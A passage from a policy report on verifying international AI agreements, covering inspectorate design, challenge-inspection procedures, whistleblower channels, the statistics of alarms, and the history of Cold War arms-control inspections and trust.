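Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback for when even this isn't enough. Inspectors have continuing access to the chips, and if they can't establish what a chip is doing, the owner switches it off and they confirm that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole building loses power. Inspectors can't learn secrets from a chip without power, and they don't have to trust any software to see that it is off. This is about as close to a zero-knowledge check as AI is likely to get, but the owner loses the use of the chips. IFP similarly objects that relying on crude methods could turn an agreement to slow AI development into an agreement to stop it.

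Access can adequately replace the missing technology only if a state is willing to grant it. Resistance would come from concerns about law, commerce and sovereignty, which Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out of their assessment. The technology was supposed to spare states from letting foreigners into their most sensitive buildings. No tested device is currently available as an alternative for a data centre that an intelligence agency shares, like the one in the earlier example.

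## Who would inspect, and what happens when the evidence is unclear?

Until engineers have better devices, people will have to do much of the checking, and states will have to agree on who sends the inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own. For thirteen years, a team of thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention leave most inspections to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague with about 100 inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare these arrangements in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and ask which would suit a treaty on AI.

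### Rivals or an international body

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that in treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 inspection arrangements. In treaties with more members, they do so in only 53 percent of arrangements, and an international body inspects in the rest. The paper came out of a research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held in April 2026, where several teams used the centre's data on 99 inspection arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015.

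The number of states in an agreement largely explains whether they inspect each other or rely on an international body. Two states need only two teams of inspectors, but 30 states would need 870 if each sent a separate team to every other state. A finding by an international body is also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

International bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the nuclear test ban organisation, the CTBTO, has a network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backstop. The ratio is limited evidence for this, because only about 21 of the 99 arrangements involve an international body and because it reflects what negotiators chose rather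 than which methods caught cheating. The IAEA is responsible for more than 1,300 sites and can't station thirty people at each of them.

States that inspect each other tend to agree on stricter checks. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored treaties from 0 to 100 on features such as depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which has more than a hundred members, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because both superpowers had the same reason and ability to demand rigorous checks. The scores depend on the team's choice of weights, which gave inspectors' independence less weight than depth of access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had several parties and used IAEA inspectors, still scored 49.

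For the United States and China, the choice of inspector may depend on what needs checking. Chennery and colleagues found that parties inspecting each other usually get close access to particular items, while international inspectors get access to wider areas. The use rule requires close access to one item, since an inspector has to examine a drone's weapon release. A search for undeclared data centres requires access to wider areas. In the same data, international bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 inspections that dealt with a challenge to a state's compliance. An accuser's own inspectors would have had the least credibility in those cases.

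Inspectors' nationality matters even in an international body. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a country with leading AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their competitors. Australia has no such companies, but it is an American ally, and the commentary admits that Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, states receive the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors and declare whether they accept each one.

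In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking UN members to consider an international body that would set standards and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By November, thirty countries and the EU had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. But the United States and China were among the AI powers that did not sign in September, and without them an inspectorate could inspect little of the world's most advanced AI.

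### A proposed inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave aside whether such a treaty is politically possible and ask what organisation it would need. They propose a new one, because they don't think the IAEA should take on AI as an extra duty. It would resemble the OPCW in how it deals with industry and the CTBTO in its technology:

- A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteer.
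- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the network found an anomaly or a member state asked.
- Some anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

They also propose that the treaty ban members from obstructing each other's satellites and other national technical means. All ten such bans in the data are in treaties between two states, so including one in a larger treaty would be new.

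Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three limits to the comparison with older treaties. First, inspectors can test whether sarin is present, but they would have to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Second, staff would be hard to keep, because an inspector at the IAEA or OPCW earns 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn 500,000 to 3 million. Third, AI changes so much within 6 to 24 months that inspectors would need to revise their procedures continually, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

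The salary gap also creates a conflict of interest, since an inspector may hope for a job at the company under inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and the firms that audit them, but these would make recruitment even harder.

### Routine, short-notice and challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a site with what its owner has declared. Britain, for instance, declares each year which plants work with certain chemicals, and the OPCW visits some of them, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department. A short-notice inspection gives the host less time to prepare. A challenge inspection starts from a specific suspicion and can take place at an undeclared site.

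| Type | At a data centre | At a weapons unit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Count chips, check seals and meters, replay a sample of jobs | Check the recorders and the hash of the weapon-release software |
| Short notice | See which jobs are running before the operator can stop them | Pick drones in the hangar before the crew can reload approved software |
| Challenge | Enter a warehouse that may contain undeclared chips | Visit a base where a source reports a hidden autonomous mode |

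An inspector could also stay at a site permanently. Scher points out that regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, possibly modelled on bank supervision, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. A resident inspector would suit a data centre better than a combat unit, which moves around and may come under fire.

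The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on suspected violations, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

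But the accused state can delay the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it learns the location at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country. It may then take up to 36 hours to bring them to the site and another 72 to argue about the site's boundary, so inspectors can wait four and a half days after arriving to get in.

In the meantime they may watch the exits and inspect departing vehicles, but not people on foot or in their own cars. This makes sense for a chemical plant, because people couldn't empty it by carrying things out themselves. But someone could carry out a model with 100 billion weights on a memory card, and a drone crew could reload approved software many times in four and a half days.

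No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states don't request one when a great power backs the suspected violator. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States, which led missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, had not requested an inspection if it had enough intelligence to choose targets. If inspections were triggered automatically, no state would have to accuse another, but a great power could still protect its ally when the members decided how to respond to the result.

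### What the host may cover

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, or let the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit just one inspector to part of the site.

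A host that withholds access to something must in return make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing isn't part of a violation. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the door.

Some of these rules would work for AI almost unchanged. A test that reports only whether a listed chemical is present resembles a secure computer that reports only pass or fail. But negotiators would have to replace the right to log off computers, because the evidence is on them. A narrower rule might let the host hide everything on a screen except the job list or the approval step.

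If an intelligence agency shares a data centre, the host could keep inspectors out of the agency's hall but let them measure the electricity going into it. Inspectors might be able to rule out a large training run there if the hall used very little power, but they couldn't tell much if it used a lot.

A weapons unit could cover a drone's camera and radio and expose only the computer that controls the weapon. If the unit has 40 drones, four of them with forbidden software, inspectors who pick ten at random have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the four. They would have to choose the ten drones on arrival and seal them immediately.

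### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the staff who built and ran the data centres.

Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 20 know, it is about 18 percent. A state can therefore lower its risk of being reported by letting fewer people know. These figures hold only if people decide independently. If the government punishes the families of people who report, the same fear may keep all 300 from doing so.

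*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests some protection for whistleblowers. Employers would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Staff could read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer and say whether they were true. An engineer who doesn't know that a project is forbidden may still notice that its declared size is wrong. Scher adds asylum for the whistleblower's family. If inspectors also offered rewards, they would pay only after confirming a report, to discourage false accusations.

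Interviews can expose deception even when the interviewees don't want to talk, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct, but in an authoritarian state this could make the interviewee afraid to speak. Polygraphs offer little help because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

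The same danger applies to other ways of watching people. Scher warns that governments could use some of the proposed measures to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Inspectors could also press engineers for trade secrets, a risk the two sides could reduce by agreeing on the questions beforehand.

Intelligence agencies can investigate a state without its permission, but other states may not believe their findings, and the findings can be wrong. An American commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the invasion, according to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*.

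Syria's case suggests that insiders may reveal little while a closed government is in power. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 its declared weapons programme appeared to be gone. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Much of the inside evidence came only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. A UN briefing, transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), reports that inspectors had since interviewed former weapons experts and collected more than 6,000 documents. The OPCW (2026) says that new information further supports its conclusion that the Assad government concealed the extent of the programme.

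Protection is incomplete in open societies too. In December 2026, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still described whistleblower protections for AI staff in the United States only as something Congress might pass.

### How much an alarm proves

Most evidence of cheating will be less clear than a confession. Suppose inspectors run a test at 1,000 data centres, of which 5 percent are cheating. The test catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest sites. It will flag 45 of the 50 cheats, along with 47.5 of the 950 honest sites on average. The chance that a flagged site is cheating is

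45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 percent.

Honest sites far outnumber dishonest ones, so a government that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong slightly more than half the time, even with a fairly good test.

A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would again flag 40.5 of the 45 cheats but only about 2.4 of the honest sites. The chance that a site with two alarms is cheating is about 94 percent. If the second check finds nothing, the chance falls to 9 percent, which is still higher than before the first alarm. But if inspectors wait for two alarms, they catch 81 percent of the cheats instead of 90.

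Making a second check independent of the first is difficult. If old cooling equipment distorts a compliant data centre's power readings and sets off an alarm, a second test of the same readings will probably give the same result. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also failed the second check, only 63 percent of the sites that set off two alarms would be cheating. Inspectors would do better to follow a suspicious power reading with a replay or an interview.

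The result also depends on how much cheating people expected beforehand, and governments will disagree about that:

| Share of sites thought to be cheating | Chance of cheating after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 77 percent |
| 5 percent | 49 percent | 94 percent |
| 30 percent | 89 percent | 99 percent |

After one alarm, a government friendly to the accused and a suspicious one could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. After a second, independent alarm, both would think cheating likely. Independent evidence can therefore partly substitute for trust, though the friendly government needs more of it to be persuaded.

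These figures are a problem for automatic challenge inspections. A monthly test with this error rate would produce about 1,100 alarms a year at 1,000 sites, and more than half would be false. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. An automatic trigger should therefore probably start a second check that takes little effort, and send inspectors only if the site also fails that check.

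### From a question to withdrawal

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out steps for handling suspected violations. A state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask the Executive Council to get a better one, with help from a group of experts if necessary, and then request a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner in an urgent case, it can ask for a meeting of all the members. It can also request a challenge inspection at any point. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether anyone broke the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection and, if so, may make it pay part of the cost.

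*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes similar steps for AI. Inspectors would first ask for clarification and then examine the suspicious site more closely, for instance by replaying more of its jobs. If doubt remained, they could ask for tests that reveal more than pass or fail, and eventually for the code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the owner switch off the chips until the investigation ended. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty when the evidence is unclear, to deter a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations.

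Penalties don't always work. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, but SIPRI reports that a decade of efforts to bring the country into compliance failed before the government changed. As a last resort, a state can stop complying with the agreement or withdraw from it. But withdrawing from a two-state treaty usually ends the inspections too, at a time when the state is most suspicious of its rival.

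These procedures are slow for software. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm on the third day of a 17-day training run. The accuser asks for an explanation, waits the full ten days and then requests a challenge inspection. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of delay, the inspectors get in on day 18, a day after the run ends. If the accuser requests the inspection immediately, the inspectors could get in on day 8, which might be early enough to meet Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond. For a drone, even a day is too long, because its crew can replace the software within hours.

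Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a drone, a finding could lapse when the hash of the weapon-release software changes.

A treaty could also separate saving the evidence from judging it. As soon as an alarm was raised, the owner would have to keep all logs and checkpoints, and give the inspectors their hashes within an hour. This would reveal no secrets, and an honest owner would lose little if the alarm was false. The diplomats could then take their ten days, because the inspectors could detect any later change to the files. A dishonest owner could still alter the records during that first hour, so the inspectors would need to have the most important hashes before the alarm.

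## In past arms control, did trust or inspection come first?

These procedures can start only after a state agrees to admit inspectors, and governments have argued since 1946 about what must happen before a state will agree. Trust here means willingness to depend on a rival that could gain by cheating or by abusing its access. Nobody measured trust at the time, so historians must infer it from what leaders said in private and the risks they took.

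### Who gives up what first?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then set up a system of supervision.

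Each order protected the side that proposed it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that the United States had sent much of its wartime army home while the Soviet Union had kept its own. American planners feared that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The Soviets asked when the Americans would destroy their bombs and never got a date.

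American officials hoped to avoid the problem by moving in stages. Dean Acheson, whose committee prepared the policy, thought a limited first stage would show whether other countries were cooperating, and that the United States could stop there if they weren't. The technical consultants who drafted the plan were unhappy about spelling out the stages because doing so implied distrust of the Soviet Union. They gave in and added a general section on them, but neither they nor Baruch decided at which stage the United States would give up its bombs.

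A better timetable would probably not have saved the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside". Soviet delegates would accept periodic visits to declared plants, but Wu notes that their proposals virtually ignored secret ones. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test.

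### Three inspections or seven

The same dispute arose in the talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in 1958. Seismographs could detect most underground tests but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In late 1961 a Soviet negotiator was still arguing that complete disarmament had to come before inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account.

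The Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960 and withdrew the idea in November 1961, according to a chronology in TIME. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he could accept two or three. He thought he was meeting an American offer, because a Soviet official had understood from conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean that the United States would settle for two to four. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

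Washington's earlier demand for 20 inspections a year came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them. If inspectors chose among 100 events at random, their chances of visiting the site of a secret test would be:

| Inspections a year | One secret test | At least one of ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 percent | 27 percent |
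| 7 | 7 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 | 20 percent | 90 percent |

The inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events. Still, neither three nor seven inspections gave much protection against a single test, though the difference between them mattered for a long series of tests. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

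Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis. President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In May 1960, when the two sides were close to a partial deal, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

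Relations improved in the first half of 1963, as Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged secret messages and Khrushchev praised a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June. But when the final talks opened in Moscow in July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The better relations still produced a treaty, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The treaty needed no access to the other side's territory because the banned tests could be detected from outside.

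The two superpowers did the same in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 they limited missile defences and stopped building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Satellites could count these launchers. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, quoting the State Department, says that intensive research had gone into ways to verify the limits without entering the other side's territory.

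In the 1972 SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union made one concession on monitoring. They promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, or deliberately hide weapons from them. Twelve years after shooting down an American U-2 spy plane, the Soviet Union had agreed to let American satellites photograph its missile fields, though they were already doing so before it agreed. The 1979 follow-up, SALT II, relied on the same methods. The United States did not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but each side said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did.

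### How the Soviet Union opened up

East-West relations were near their worst when a conference on military confidence-building opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner the previous September, and its negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November because NATO was deploying new missiles in Europe. The Stockholm conference, with 35 states, was the only East-West arms negotiation then under way. Its main practical subject was military exercises, which can be mistaken for preparations for an attack or used to hide them.

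NATO wanted states to announce their exercises and accept inspections, while the Soviet Union preferred declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Kosaka argues in *Overcoming the Second Cold War* that the conference was useful even during this deadlock. Foreign ministers attended the opening, where Gromyko, now Soviet foreign minister, agreed with his American counterpart to resume separate talks on troop cuts.

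The Soviet position on inspection changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) credits the change to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. In late August 1986 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told the conference in person that his country was ready to accept inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

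Under the agreement that followed in September, a state planning an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to give 42 days' notice and invite observers. Other states could also send four officers to inspect an exercise, and the host had no right to refuse. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) counts only five of these inspections in 1987. So few visits could do little to prevent a surprise attack, and Lundin sees the breakthrough as the principle that states had to accept inspection. He adds that the military resisted this principle in several countries, not only in the Soviet Union.

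A private American organisation had meanwhile gained access to a more sensitive area. On 22 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations near each country's nuclear test site. The Soviet government approved the idea within a week. Cochran (1987), the physicist who negotiated the project, reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July and two more opened by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

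The project aimed to show that states could verify a test ban, but its data were also relevant to an old US government accusation that some Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty both countries had signed. The US government estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, which lose less energy in the rock deep under Kazakhstan than under Nevada. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. The stations in Kazakhstan could help correct this error by recording American tests, whose size the US government knew. Cochran, who wanted a test ban, reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

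Both governments restricted the project. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in July 1985, so at first the stations had none to record. After testing resumed in February 1987, a Soviet officer flew to each station before every test and had the instruments switched off and sealed. Because of delays in restarting the instruments, the stations were down about half the time over the next weeks. The scientists did get advance notice of Soviet tests, which nobody outside the country had received before.

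The Reagan administration, which opposed a test ban, limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days in the United States. It also barred them from the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused these terms, so for a time only the American scientists could work near the other country's test site.

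### From five inspections to hundreds

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, gave inspectors far more access. American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. The two sides could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year. Most inspectors counted missiles, checked buildings or watched crews destroy equipment. Only a few inspections, including those that measured neutrons from SS-20 canisters, touched on warhead design. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

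Neither country assumed the other had become harmless. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout their visits. The United States created an agency to run its side of the inspections, and one of the agency's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence. The director of the FBI chose the first person to hold that post.

The START treaty of July 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the treaty's verification system as by far the most detailed until then, with a 74-page inspection protocol. The treaty also gave each side data that inspectors couldn't collect by looking at a missile on the ground.

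During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, which includes measurements such as its acceleration and the times its stages separate. The United States and the Soviet Union had long tried to intercept each other's signals, and the Americans had complained about Soviet encryption. START required both sides to broadcast telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to hand over recordings afterwards with the information needed to interpret them.

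Analysts could use these data to check how heavy a load a missile could carry. If an upper stage in space pushes with a force of 20,000 newtons and its instruments show an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the stage and its load have a mass of

20,000 ÷ 10 = 2,000 kilograms.

The analysts could then subtract the mass of the stage and its fuel to find the mass of the load. A missile that lifted more than its owner had declared might be able to carry extra warheads. The exchange revealed a good deal about each side's missiles, but both sides had already been learning some of it by eavesdropping, so they gave up less additional secrecy than they would have by opening a design office.

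### Small steps or a new leader?

These agreements progressed from a few observers at exercises to hundreds of inspections and finally to missile data, but governments had little time to see the small steps work before taking larger ones. That makes it less likely that the small steps built the trust for the large ones. The seismic stations had been running for less than two months when Akhromeyev accepted inspections in Stockholm. The INF Treaty came at the end of the same year as the first five Stockholm inspections. According to Harahan, American officials were already calling the treaty a precursor to START in the spring of 1988, before any INF inspection had begun.

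A change in Soviet leadership fits the dates better. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests before any foreign seismologist arrived, and the same small group around him accepted inspections at the Stockholm talks. He also came to power before the Soviet leadership decided that much of the military's secrecy hid waste. By this account, a decision in Moscow led to both access and better relations.

But new leadership alone doesn't explain the change. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko had also been new leaders in the early 1980s, and neither opened Soviet territory to inspectors. Hotta finds that Gorbachev began with no concrete plan and that for much of 1986 his announcements ran ahead of what Soviet diplomats did. Earlier dialogue had not produced the decision to open up, but when he was ready to make a concession, the Stockholm conference had already spent two years on a Western proposal for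 inspections that he could accept.

The American side had to move too, by dropping its demand for INF inspections anywhere at any time.

START is the strongest evidence that access built trust, because its negotiators had three years of INF inspections to draw on by the time they finished. During those inspections, each military practiced hosting inspectors and saw that a visit need not end in disaster. Even so, nobody can say how START would have turned out without them, because Gorbachev was still in power and the Cold War was ending. The seismic project is weaker evidence. Its findings should have reduced American suspicion, but the administration didn't want a test ban and had little reason to be persuaded.

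### Where access never came or didn't last

The history of biological weapons suggests that a friendly leader is not enough to ensure compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran a very large weapons programme in violation of it. The programme continued under Gorbachev while he was opening missile bases to American inspectors.

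After a Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, an American and British team visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September the three countries agreed on mutual visits. Their teams visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the countries couldn't agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, and Russia complained about the arrangements for its own visits abroad. The process broke down in the mid-1990s without the Western teams seeing the main Russian military sites.

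Relations between the presidents were unusually good at the time, so distrust between them can't explain the failure. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had overruled the military on exercises. Yeltsin either could not or would not do the same on biology, where an honest inspection might have exposed a crime rather than just carelessness. The visits also reached Western pharmaceutical plants, whose owners had commercial secrets to protect.

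Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began trying to add a verification system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. War on the Rocks lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the causes. Governments signed the convention more than fifty years ago, and it still has no verification system.

New START failed in a different way, after its inspections had worked for years. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in 2010, limited themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and carried out more than 300 inspections. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing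 Western support for Ukraine, although Russia said it would still respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues report that nothing has replaced it.

U.S. arms inspections with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, suggest that access does not reliably produce lasting trust. The two sides had inspected each other, with interruptions, since 1988. The inspections supplied information while they lasted, and both sides kept them going through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They did not survive Russia's later war against Ukraine, in which the United States armed Ukraine.

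### What the record supports

| Case | Trust beforehand | Access | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Low and falling | None | Neither |
| Test ban, 1963 | Low, then slightly better | None | Relations, but access didn't follow |
| SALT, 1972 | Some | Satellites only | Satellite technology |
| Stockholm and seismic stations, 1986 | Low | A few visits, three stations | Soviet leadership |
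| INF, 1987 | Growing | Hundreds of inspections | Soviet leadership, then the terms of access |
| START, 1991 | Higher | Inspections and telemetry | Relations and INF access, together |
| Biological sites, 1990s | High between presidents | Civilian sites, hardly any military ones | Russian leadership |
| New START, 2020–2026 | Collapsing | Inspections ended | Relations |

The entries on trust are rough judgements, and another historian might change several of them. The cases also aren't independent. Almost all involve Washington and Moscow, the 1980s agreements were all made under the same Soviet leader, and negotiators copied from earlier treaties. The table can't establish a general rule, because it has so few cases and because leaders, technology and military needs often changed together.

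The record counts against the strong version of both positions. Governments never accepted large-scale inspection while both sides remained as hostile as before, so demanding it was not enough to get it. But the governments that signed the INF Treaty didn't trust each other much either, or they wouldn't have needed escorts, counterintelligence officers and 340 inspections. They first needed something closer to a political decision that the risk of being seen was worth taking. Soviet leaders made that decision in 1986, after refusing to in 1946 and 1963.

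Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more to them. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and working methods that states can extend quickly once they have the political will.

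The IAEA's history is the best support for this advice. Its early inspections missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accepted it. Governments could build on an agency that already had staff, procedures and agreements with most of the world. Baker finds that the strongest system in each group of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure.

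Not every weak system grew stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention was incomplete at the start, and nobody completed it. Verification can also become weaker. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia had no explicit verification provisions and relied on START's, and New START's inspections were simpler than START's, partly because the older ones had cost so much. An early, limited system makes later tightening cheaper and faster, but it can miss a great deal in the meantime, and the IAEA tightened its system only after the shock of Iraq.

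## For AI, must trust come before access or access before trust?

A government that signs an arms agreement with a rival takes two risks. The rival may secretly break the agreement, and the rival's inspectors may use what they see for something other than checking compliance. People who argue about whether trust or access must come first often have different risks in mind.

### Two kinds of trust

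Trust in compliance means being willing to rely on a rival to keep its promise, while trust in restraint means being willing to let the rival's inspectors in even though they could exploit what they learn. A state can have one without the other. An American general might be fairly confident that China will keep humans in charge of major operations, because no Chinese leader wants software to start a war, but still expect Chinese inspectors to search American drones for weak points.

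Verification can replace much of the trust that a rival will comply. Suppose a government will sign only if the chance of an undetected violation is at most 5 percent. Without inspections, it has to be at least 95 percent sure that the rival will comply. If inspections would catch 90 percent of violations, it could sign even if it thought the rival had a 50 percent chance of cheating, because the chance of an undetected violation would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. If inspections would catch 95 percent, it could sign even if it was certain the rival would cheat.

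Checks that catch more violations also tend to reveal more to inspectors, so the host has to trust more in their restraint. This trade-off is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Confidential verification weakens the link between catching violations and revealing information, but both sides still have to trust the equipment.

Twenty visits without a discrepancy give inspectors some evidence that the host is complying, but they give the host much less evidence that the inspectors won't exploit what they learn. An inspector who noticed a weak point in a drone would keep quiet about it until a war. The host's trust in the inspectors' restraint therefore probably has to come more from control over what they can take away than from a good record.

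### The case for access first

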